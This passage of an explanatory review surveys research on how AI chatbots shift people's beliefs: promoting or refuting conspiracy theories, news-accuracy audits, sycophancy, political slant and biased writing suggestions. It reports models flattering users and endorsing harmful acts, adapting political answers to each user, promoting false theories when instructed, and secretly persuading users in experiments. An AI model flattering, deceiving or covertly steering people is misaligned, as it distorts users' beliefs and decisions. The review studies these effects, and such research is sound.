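Large shifts in belief were also more common towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. After the AI had argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in support of it on social media fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for one, the share rose by about 9 points, which was not clearly different from zero. These were only stated intentions, but they suggest that false beliefs people get from AI may spread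 less from person to person than the change in private opinion implies.

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its success at promoting the theories by about two-thirds without clearly weakening its arguments against them. Part of the reduction came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which it did not argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

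However, an AI can mislead people without lying. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. An AI arguing that the moon landings were fake could truthfully point out that the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and that governments have lied about other things. Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini and Grok did, although its share of false claims was about half theirs. This is only weak evidence that an AI can persuade people without lying, because it comes from just three models that differ in many ways.

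### Looking up political facts

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimated that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. They then ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after the research.

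Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where the lead researchers worked, reports that this happened on all four issues, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive. Telling a chatbot to persuade therefore doesn't necessarily leave people worse informed. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers had also given the AI a conclusion that was nearly always false.

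In two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey (*AI chatbots and political learning*) found that people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. If chatbots mostly replace searches, these results imply that chatbots will make little difference to what people know about established political issues. They could make more difference to people who would not have looked anything up, because a chatbot takes less effort to use. Search engines increasingly return AI-written summaries too, so it will be harder to compare chatbots with search engines in future studies.

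These trials measured knowledge while the help was fresh, whereas in the four-week study of misinformation people's unaided accuracy declined.

### False claims that people don't notice

People may not notice a chatbot's mistakes well enough to protect themselves from them. In their trials of AI against expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the persuaders' claims and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and this suspicion was 0.05, which means that inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

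Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion, so falsehoods apparently neither helped nor hurt the persuader. Since an AI can persuade effectively by making more claims, a campaign has little reason to prefer an AI that stops when it runs out of facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One plausible reason is that a model pushed to supply more facts than it has will make some up.

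Experience with an AI does not necessarily help either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five two-answer questions about science, logic and probability with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

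When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent. When they did not learn the answers, the accurate AI persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 per cent, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive. People tended to trust the AI from the start and lost that trust only when they had evidence against it. In a later experiment with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

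The choice of questions makes this look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers chose hard ones, on which students in a preliminary test scored 47 per cent, no better than guessing. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was also the one the participant felt least sure about. People who know something about a subject do better, and Liu and colleagues' quiz takers followed Claude less after they had been confident that it was wrong. But people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know, and whether they discover a mistake depends on the subject. They will notice bad advice about a recipe when they eat the food, but may never learn that a figure for asylum claims was false.

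### How accurate chatbots are about the news

In a 2025 audit organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. Almost half the answers had at least one significant problem, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 31 per cent had serious problems with sources and 20 per cent had major factual errors. The EBU and BBC also found that, in the BBC's tests alone, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since an earlier study.

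Later audits disagree about how bad the problem is. Forum AI, a start-up, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The answers that looked most professional and seemed to have the strongest citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so its figures also depend on that model's accuracy.

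The British fact-checking charity Full Fact used human checkers and was more positive. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of the questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive questions. The most common problems were that chatbots presented old figures as current or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

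It may seem strange that tools with so many flawed answers leave people as well informed as a search engine does. One reason is that the audits count flawed answers, and a long answer has many chances to contain a mistake. If errors occur independently,

*share of answers with at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − share of claims that are false)ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of claims in an answer. When standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 4.5 per cent of its claims were false, and conversations in that experiment contained about 12.6 claims of the kind the researchers checked. The formula gives 1 − 0.955^12.6, or about 44 per cent. By that standard nearly half of the conversations would have failed an audit, yet they made people's beliefs much more accurate on average. Errors probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower the figure.

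Even so, one false claim about when the polls close can matter more than twelve true ones. The audits also focus on recent news, which chatbots handle less well than subjects people have written about for years.

### Who keeps an AI accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if people can't screen out false claims, the accuracy of persuasive AI depends mainly on the companies that develop the models and on the campaigns, charities and firms that deploy them. The conspiracy experiments show how much a developer can do. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of cases and refused in another 15.6 per cent. Belief fell by 14 points overall. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied, so this protection was possible in a leading model but not standard.

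Competition alone may not make the instruction to be truthful standard practice. In the first two experiments, people who talked to the AI that promoted conspiracy theories rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who talked to the one that refuted them. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more. A company that judged its chatbot by customer ratings could therefore fail to notice that it was misleading people. A campaign that wants to mislead voters can leave out the instruction, or use a freely available model and remove its safeguards.

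Checking individual claims would not be enough, because an AI can use true statements to support a false conclusion. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that lent conspiracy theories some legitimacy. To prevent this, a developer has to decide which conclusions the evidence supports, an editorial decision like choosing how many sides of a dispute to present.

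People can be inaccurate too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a voter who hears from a careful chatbot instead of a careless canvasser may end up better informed. Search engines can also mislead people. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claim (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

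Chatbots have a harder time matching the accuracy of professional journalism. When a chatbot misreports a BBC story, it adds its own mistakes to any the BBC made, so a reader who would otherwise have read the story is worse off. That reader may be fairly typical, since people who get news from chatbots are unusually interested in news and mostly have other sources. A chatbot that makes some mistakes could still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have relied on a rumour or a guess.

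## How chatbots that agree with their users affect beliefs

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Suppose a woman writes that her brother forgot her birthday and that she has ignored his calls ever since, then asks whether that was fair. The chatbot could reply that she is right to protect herself from people who don't value her, or that anyone can forget a birthday and her brother may not know why she is angry. The second reply is probably better advice, but she may well prefer the first. A model is sycophantic if it tends to agree with, flatter or validate its users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

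### How training rewards agreement

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes how chatbots develop a tendency to agree with users during post-training. The model writes between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A second model learns from these rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Because people tend to rank agreeable answers higher, the first model learns to agree with users.

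Even a slight preference for agreeable replies could make a chatbot much more agreeable. Suppose people choose the agreeable reply over the frank one in 55 of every 100 comparisons. The agreeable reply then gets a slightly higher predicted score, and a model trained hard to maximise that score might agree nearly every time. In a 2024 paper quoted by Fortune (2026), the AI company Anthropic called sycophancy a "general behavior of AI assistants" and attributed it partly to people's preferences.

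In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison, the automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users usually like a flattering model, so asking them whether they like it is a poor way to detect flattery.

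### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with people. When responding to ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. Its chart shows differences from the human rate, so this seems to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87 per cent.

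The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

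The 51 per cent is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers chose only posts that people had condemned, so the human rate was zero, and a model choosing verdicts at random would have scored 50 per cent. The requests for advice are better evidence, although most of the models' answers to them gave no explicit verdict and were left out of the rate. In a third test, models endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, on which they gave an explicit verdict. A typical model gave one on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 acts, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of the total. However, leaving out neutral answers may make the models look less sycophantic, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took a neutral answer as approval.

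Other tests define sycophancy differently, so their percentages are not comparable. Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, measured how often models flattered users who disputed an answer. The rate ranged from about 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and then-new models such as GPT-4.1 tended to flatter more than their predecessors. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test that found sycophancy in 58 per cent of conversations about mathematics and medicine, but that figure includes cases in which a model rightly accepted a user's correction of its mistake.

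All these figures describe models from 2025 or earlier. Timoneda's audit covered models available in July 2026, but it tested whether they adapt their opinions to the user, not whether they give bad advice.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The table gives the difference in participants' ratings between the flattering and the critical AI, on scales from 1 to 7.

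| Experiment | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the differences for people's own conflicts would be about 17 and 8 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

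Participants still rated the flattering AI's replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users also gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. A company could therefore lose customers by removing the flattery, and could make the problem worse by training its next model on users' ratings.

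The second experiment is the most useful for comparing AI with people. Participants read the same AI-written replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants trusted the replies more and rated them more highly when they thought a person had written them, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the flattery affected their judgment. Flattery from an AI therefore seems to be about as effective as the same words from a stranger. If AI has more influence here, it is probably because it flatters more often and is always available.

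The experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, because every participant got one or the other. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They also measured people's views only after a single exchange.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Their five studies had 3,075 participants, including a sample matched to the American census that they followed for three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI gives emotional support immediately but gradually makes dealing with other people feel like more work. This changes people's relationships rather than their opinions, but it could affect their opinions later if they start asking friends for advice less often.

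### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement also makes political views more extreme in three experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to validate one group's views and question another's, and gave it no instructions for a third group. A control group talked with it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

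The control group, which talked about pets, makes it possible to separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Iyer reports that, compared with this group, people who talked to the flattering chatbot had attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and were 4.04 points more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, so flattery accounted for just over half of the gap in extremity between the two chatbots. If the same was true of the quarrels, Cheng and colleagues' figures are nearly double the effect of flattery alone.

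GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. This matters because most people use chatbots without telling them to flatter. The result suggests either that the ordinary version agreed less on gun control than on personal disputes, or that its agreement had too little effect for the experiment to detect.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Some flattering chatbots praised the person's view without giving facts, and others supplied facts that supported it. The flattering and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on the extremity of people's views only when they supplied facts. Praise made the conversation more enjoyable but did not measurably change how extreme those views were.

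People tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair", and the effects were stronger among those who thought their adviser was objective.

### Why one-sided facts convince even careful people

Someone who reasons perfectly can still go wrong if a chatbot selects the evidence to suit her. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain this with probability theory. A rational person updates her belief as follows:

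*new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the belief is false)*

Suppose a chatbot user thinks there is an even chance that a supplement improves memory. Ten studies have tested it; three found a benefit and seven did not. Suppose also that a positive result is twice as likely if the supplement works, and a negative result twice as likely if it doesn't. If the chatbot tells her only about the three positive studies, the odds double three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, and she becomes 89 per cent sure that the supplement works. If it told her about all ten, the odds would fall to 1:16, and she would be about 6 per cent sure. The chatbot told her nothing false, and her only mistake was to assume that it had not picked the studies to suit her.

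Batista and Griffiths tested how agreeable chatbots affect beliefs by having people work out a hidden rule about numbers. Among the 105 who used GPT without special instructions, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. Another group, shown random examples that fitted the true rule, had to deal with numbers they had not expected and did better. According to United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a team led by Kartik Chandra at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that an agreeable chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational person into delusion.

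Ordinary chatbots look worse in the number puzzle than in the gun control experiment, possibly because companies train their models to be careful about politics but not about number puzzles. Timoneda's audit supports this explanation.

### When chatbots adapt their politics to the user

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, an invented user made small talk and gradually revealed an opinion on a topic, then asked the AI for its view and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts differed only in the user's opinion, which Timoneda assigned at random, so any consistent difference in the answers was caused by that opinion. Two AI models scored the answers. They agreed 94 per cent of the time, and their scores matched a human coder's fairly well.

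The systems differed most on abortion. The table uses a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Answers that took no position | Average position, from the least to the most liberal for any group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
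| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers to compare |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else, but the positions it took were not consistently conservative. Gemma, an open model from Google that is separate from the company's Gemini chatbot, never took a position.

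Most of the systems gave few direct answers, so their averages are uncertain. When Timoneda assumed that every missing answer went against the pattern, only GPT's result on abortion still held. But a system can show a leaning before anyone asks for its view. By the time users had finished describing their opinions, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, although it later declined to take a position in most cases.

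On questions with a settled answer, the systems mostly did not adapt their answers to the user's views. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers almost the same answer, close to the scientific consensus. Gemma avoided taking a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok's answers to sceptics moved away from the consensus, and about a quarter of them sided with the sceptics outright.

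Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, where agreeing with the user does no harm. Every system agreed readily, including those that said least about abortion. Their developers therefore probably trained or instructed them to show restraint on politics, and could remove that restraint. It can also depend on the topic, since DeepSeek usually took sides on Catalan independence and adapted its answer to the user, while Claude almost never took sides.

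The audit measured what the systems wrote, not whether anyone believed it. Timoneda also did not use the consumer apps, which add their own instructions and may remember earlier conversations. OpenAI has said this memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, so the apps might adapt more to a regular user than the audit suggests.

### What people would have done otherwise

Tappin objects that Cheng and colleagues have not shown that sycophantic AI does harm compared with what people would otherwise do. Their experiments compare an AI that takes the user's side with one that takes the other side. In one, the critical AI had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The people who agreed with users less often than the models did were mostly anonymous Reddit users and advice columnists. A woman who is ignoring her brother's calls, for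 example, would probably talk to her husband or a friend instead, and they may take her side even more readily than a chatbot would.

Suppose a chatbot would endorse her behaviour 87 per cent of the time, strangers 39 per cent and her friends 95 per cent. The figure for friends is invented, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure how often friends agree. She would hear slightly less agreement if the chatbot replaced her friends, but more than twice as much if it replaced strangers. The same chatbot could therefore make her more or less fair to her brother, depending on whom she would otherwise have asked.

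Tappin finds the same problem in other research on chatbots. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders, patients improved over four weeks. But the control group was on a waiting list, which may itself make people feel worse, and a human therapist might have done as well or better. When researchers did compare chatbots with human experts, people sometimes learned more about science from the chatbot than from the experts' written material, and sometimes less. Fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT were less helpful for judging headlines than fact-checks designed by human researchers.

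This objection is convincing against the claim that sycophancy is harmful overall, but there are reasons to think a chatbot's agreement differs from a friend's. The woman knows her friend is loyal and can discount what he says, whereas people tend to think a flattering chatbot is objective. A friend may also know the brother or hear his side later. And if flattering AI makes human company feel like more work, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, it may gradually replace the friend she would otherwise have asked.

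Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning people with a real conflict to discuss it with a chatbot, a friend of their choice, or nobody. Tappin also recommends diaries and experiments in which people give up chatbots for a while, to find out what they do instead.

### Influence without a direction of its own

A chatbot that agrees with its users can push their beliefs apart without changing the average. Suppose two people rate their support for gun control at 30 and 70, and a flattering chatbot pushes each of them 2.7 points further from the middle. They end at 27.3 and 72.7, so the average is still 50, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 45.4. A chatbot that argued for gun control would raise the average instead. It would probably also bring the two closer together, because persuasion tends to move opponents more than supporters.

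An AI could therefore have a large influence on a society without changing average opinion. People would also have trouble noticing this influence, since each would hear only that they were already right. So far the measured effects on political views are small and come from chatbots that researchers told to flatter users. Ordinary chatbots may bring people's views closer together on some subjects. The data editor of the Financial Times argues that AI tends to move people towards mainstream and expert opinion, according to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026). The answers on climate change mostly fit his argument, but GPT-5.5's answers on abortion do not.

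A chatbot that agrees with only one side can also push overall opinion toward that side. In February 2026, Grok 3 adapted to both sides on abortion when it took a position, with answers averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, but its answers to liberals were at or slightly below the middle of the scale. If users believed those answers, conservatives would become surer of their views and liberals less sure, so overall opinion would move to the right. An ordinary test of bias would have missed most of this change, because Grok's average position moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 with refusals counted as neutral.

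## How slanted answers and writing suggestions shift views

A flattering chatbot pushes liberals and conservatives apart, but a slanted one pushes both in the same direction, and it can do so without being instructed to persuade. A tenant who asks about rent control may get an answer that opens with the families who could afford to stay in their homes, or one that opens with the flats that developers decided not to build. Both answers can be true, yet they may leave her with different opinions. Writing suggestions can also change her views. If she starts an email to her councillor, an AI assistant may suggest ending a sentence with an argument she had not considered, and she may accept the suggestion and later come to believe the argument.

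### Answers that nobody meant to be persuasive

Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment that compared GPT-4o's summaries of historical events, written in response to simple queries, with Wikipedia's accounts. The AI's summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked it to persuade them. The shift was subtle, and Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that it can occur even when the summary is accurate. Checking the facts would therefore not reveal it. Wikipedia is a sensible comparison because many people would otherwise have read it, but it may be slanted too.

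In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter and colleagues (2024) had American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with a language model over five exchanges. Nobody had told the models to favour either candidate. Afterwards, 24 per cent of the people who had started out neutral leaned towards Biden, and nearly 20 per cent of Trump's supporters had become less supportive of him. Biden's supporters did not change significantly. In a simulated vote, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Ratings drifting back towards the middle would not by itself explain the result, because both candidates should then have lost support. But the models are now old, and few voters spend five exchanges comparing candidates with a chatbot outside a study.

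Other researchers gave chatbots a slant on purpose. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which hidden instructions told a chatbot to respond as, for example, a "radical left U.S. Democrat". People used it to learn about subjects on which few of them had firm views, such as covenant marriage, and tended to move towards its side. They also played a mayor dividing $100 between four city services. Democrats gave more to public safety after consulting a conservative chatbot, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. The roles that produced these shifts were far more partisan than an ordinary chatbot's answers.

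In all three experiments, the researchers chose the subject and made sure that people read about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) left both to the participants. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

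| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of secret persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, the shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have an openly persuasive conversation.

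This is the closest test so far of what a slanted chatbot does in everyday use, and it is evidence against the idea that small nudges add up quickly. The estimate is imprecise, though. If the three groups were equally large, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so the true effect could be zero or three times the estimate. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow the margin. The open conversation also came at the end, which gave its effect less time to fade.

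What the trial shows depends on how often people brought up the policy. If they rarely did, it shows that people seldom encounter slant on any one economic policy, not that they resist it when they do. A commercial chatbot could be slanted on hundreds of subjects, and someone who asks it about politics every day would encounter that slant much more often.

### How slanted the chatbots are

Audits have often found that chatbots lean left. In 2024, the Centre for Policy Studies, a London think tank, found a left-leaning bias in 23 of the 24 AI systems it tested, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. More recent results vary widely with the method.

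Many researchers give models political questionnaires. Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a test that places people on an economic and a social axis. In another study from that year, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Questionnaires require models to agree or disagree with bare statements, which users rarely ask them to do.

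A Swedish team tested six models on tasks closer to ordinary use, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The researchers had the models write about 107 political issues in 77 formats, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. They then compared more than 148,000 texts with the positions that Sweden's parties took in the 2026 election. The models usually ended up near the middle and favoured no single party. Grok was the exception, deviating clearly on migration, crime and gender.

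Danish researchers asked chatbots which party people should vote for and found that all the most popular ones tended to favour certain parties (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). A model can write balanced texts on most issues and still name the same few parties whenever someone insists on a recommendation.

Whether an audit finds slant also depends on where the researchers place the political center. Support for tax-funded healthcare is ordinary in Sweden but counts as left-wing in the United States, so the same text could be rated centrist in one audit and slanted in another.

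Researchers also reach different conclusions because they count refusals differently. Suppose a model declines to take a side in 90 of 100 conversations and gives a left-leaning answer in the other ten. Researchers who count only direct answers will find that it always leans left, while those who score a refusal as neutral will find it almost balanced. A model can also refuse selectively. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English.

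Developers' own tests instead measure how a model responds to prompts from different viewpoints. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts in five versions, each with a different slant, and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic asks its model to argue opposite positions and checks that it treats them alike. A model could pass both tests and still favor one side when a user asks a neutral question.

Most audits also send their questions through a programming interface rather than the app that people use. *What does ChatGPT say about the election* (2026), on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports an audit that avoided this. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension put political questions to their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations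 on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

Since ChatGPT never gives quite the same answer twice, the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from chance:

*effect of memory = gap between an answer with memory and one without − gap between two answers without memory*

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers, and neither its tone nor the political lean of the sites it cited changed. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that regular users get much weaker agreement than Timoneda's scripted users got by pressing for an opinion.

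The team repeated the audit with 167 users a week after the election. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that when people asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, most often a Democrat. Before the election, it had cited an official source of voting information in 78 per cent of its answers to such questions, but afterwards it never did. An audit can therefore go out of date within days, even without a developer trying to change a model's politics as xAI did with Grok.

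A Financial Times analysis examined how conversations with chatbots shifted the views of simulated people on 61 topics. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right, according to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*. On average, hardliners on both sides moved away from extreme beliefs. Real users may be more stubborn than simulated ones.

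### Suggestions that become the writer's own words

In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023). Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to give the same opinion in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice the bias. Those who spent several minutes on their paragraph were influenced too, so haste does not explain the result. A repeat of the experiment on another topic had a similar outcome.

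*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardised tests. The assistant's suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's position on both left-leaning and right-leaning issues, so a general drift of opinion in one direction cannot explain the results. The shift occurred among people of all political leanings.

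To rule out that people were simply learning new arguments, the researchers also showed some participants similar suggestions as a fixed text. This moved attitudes less than suggestions that appeared during writing. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* summarises their explanation that people write the biased view themselves, and that earlier psychological research shows writing an opinion can lead someone to hold it. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

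The comparison with fixed text fits this explanation but does not prove it. A suggestion that appears mid-sentence may also interrupt the writer before she thinks of her own argument. Someone who has just handed in an essay against the death penalty may want her survey answers to match it. If so, some of the shift could disappear after the study.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in views. Warnings have worked better in conversation, both in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* and in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which reports that a general warning gave some protection.

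Knowing that AI wrote a text does not seem to stop it from persuading people. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Labeling the messages as AI-written made no significant difference, although about 95 per cent of the people who saw the label believed it. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade her can look for weaknesses in its next argument, but a person writing an essay is busy finishing her sentence, and once she has accepted a suggestion, she would have to argue against her own draft. That would explain why the warnings failed, but the studies used different warnings and topics, so there may be other explanations.

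The researchers chose the slant in these experiments, so the results show what a biased writing assistant can do but not how biased ordinary ones are. The audits of chatbots are a poor guide to bias in the short suggestions that appear in an email program.

### Small shifts in the same direction

A slight lean in one direction can change a result even when much stronger persuasion from opposing sides cancels out. Suppose 2 million people in an American state ask the same chatbot about a ballot measure, and its lean moves 1 in 100 of them, or 20,000 people, from No to Yes. The Yes and No campaigns each get 100,000 voters into an openly persuasive conversation and win over 21 in 100. Each campaign takes 21,000 votes from the other, so 42,000 people change their minds but the totals stay the same. The chatbot moves fewer than half as many people, but each switch takes a vote from No and adds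 one to Yes, so it could overturn a No lead of less than 40,000. Naaman made a similar point in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, saying that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

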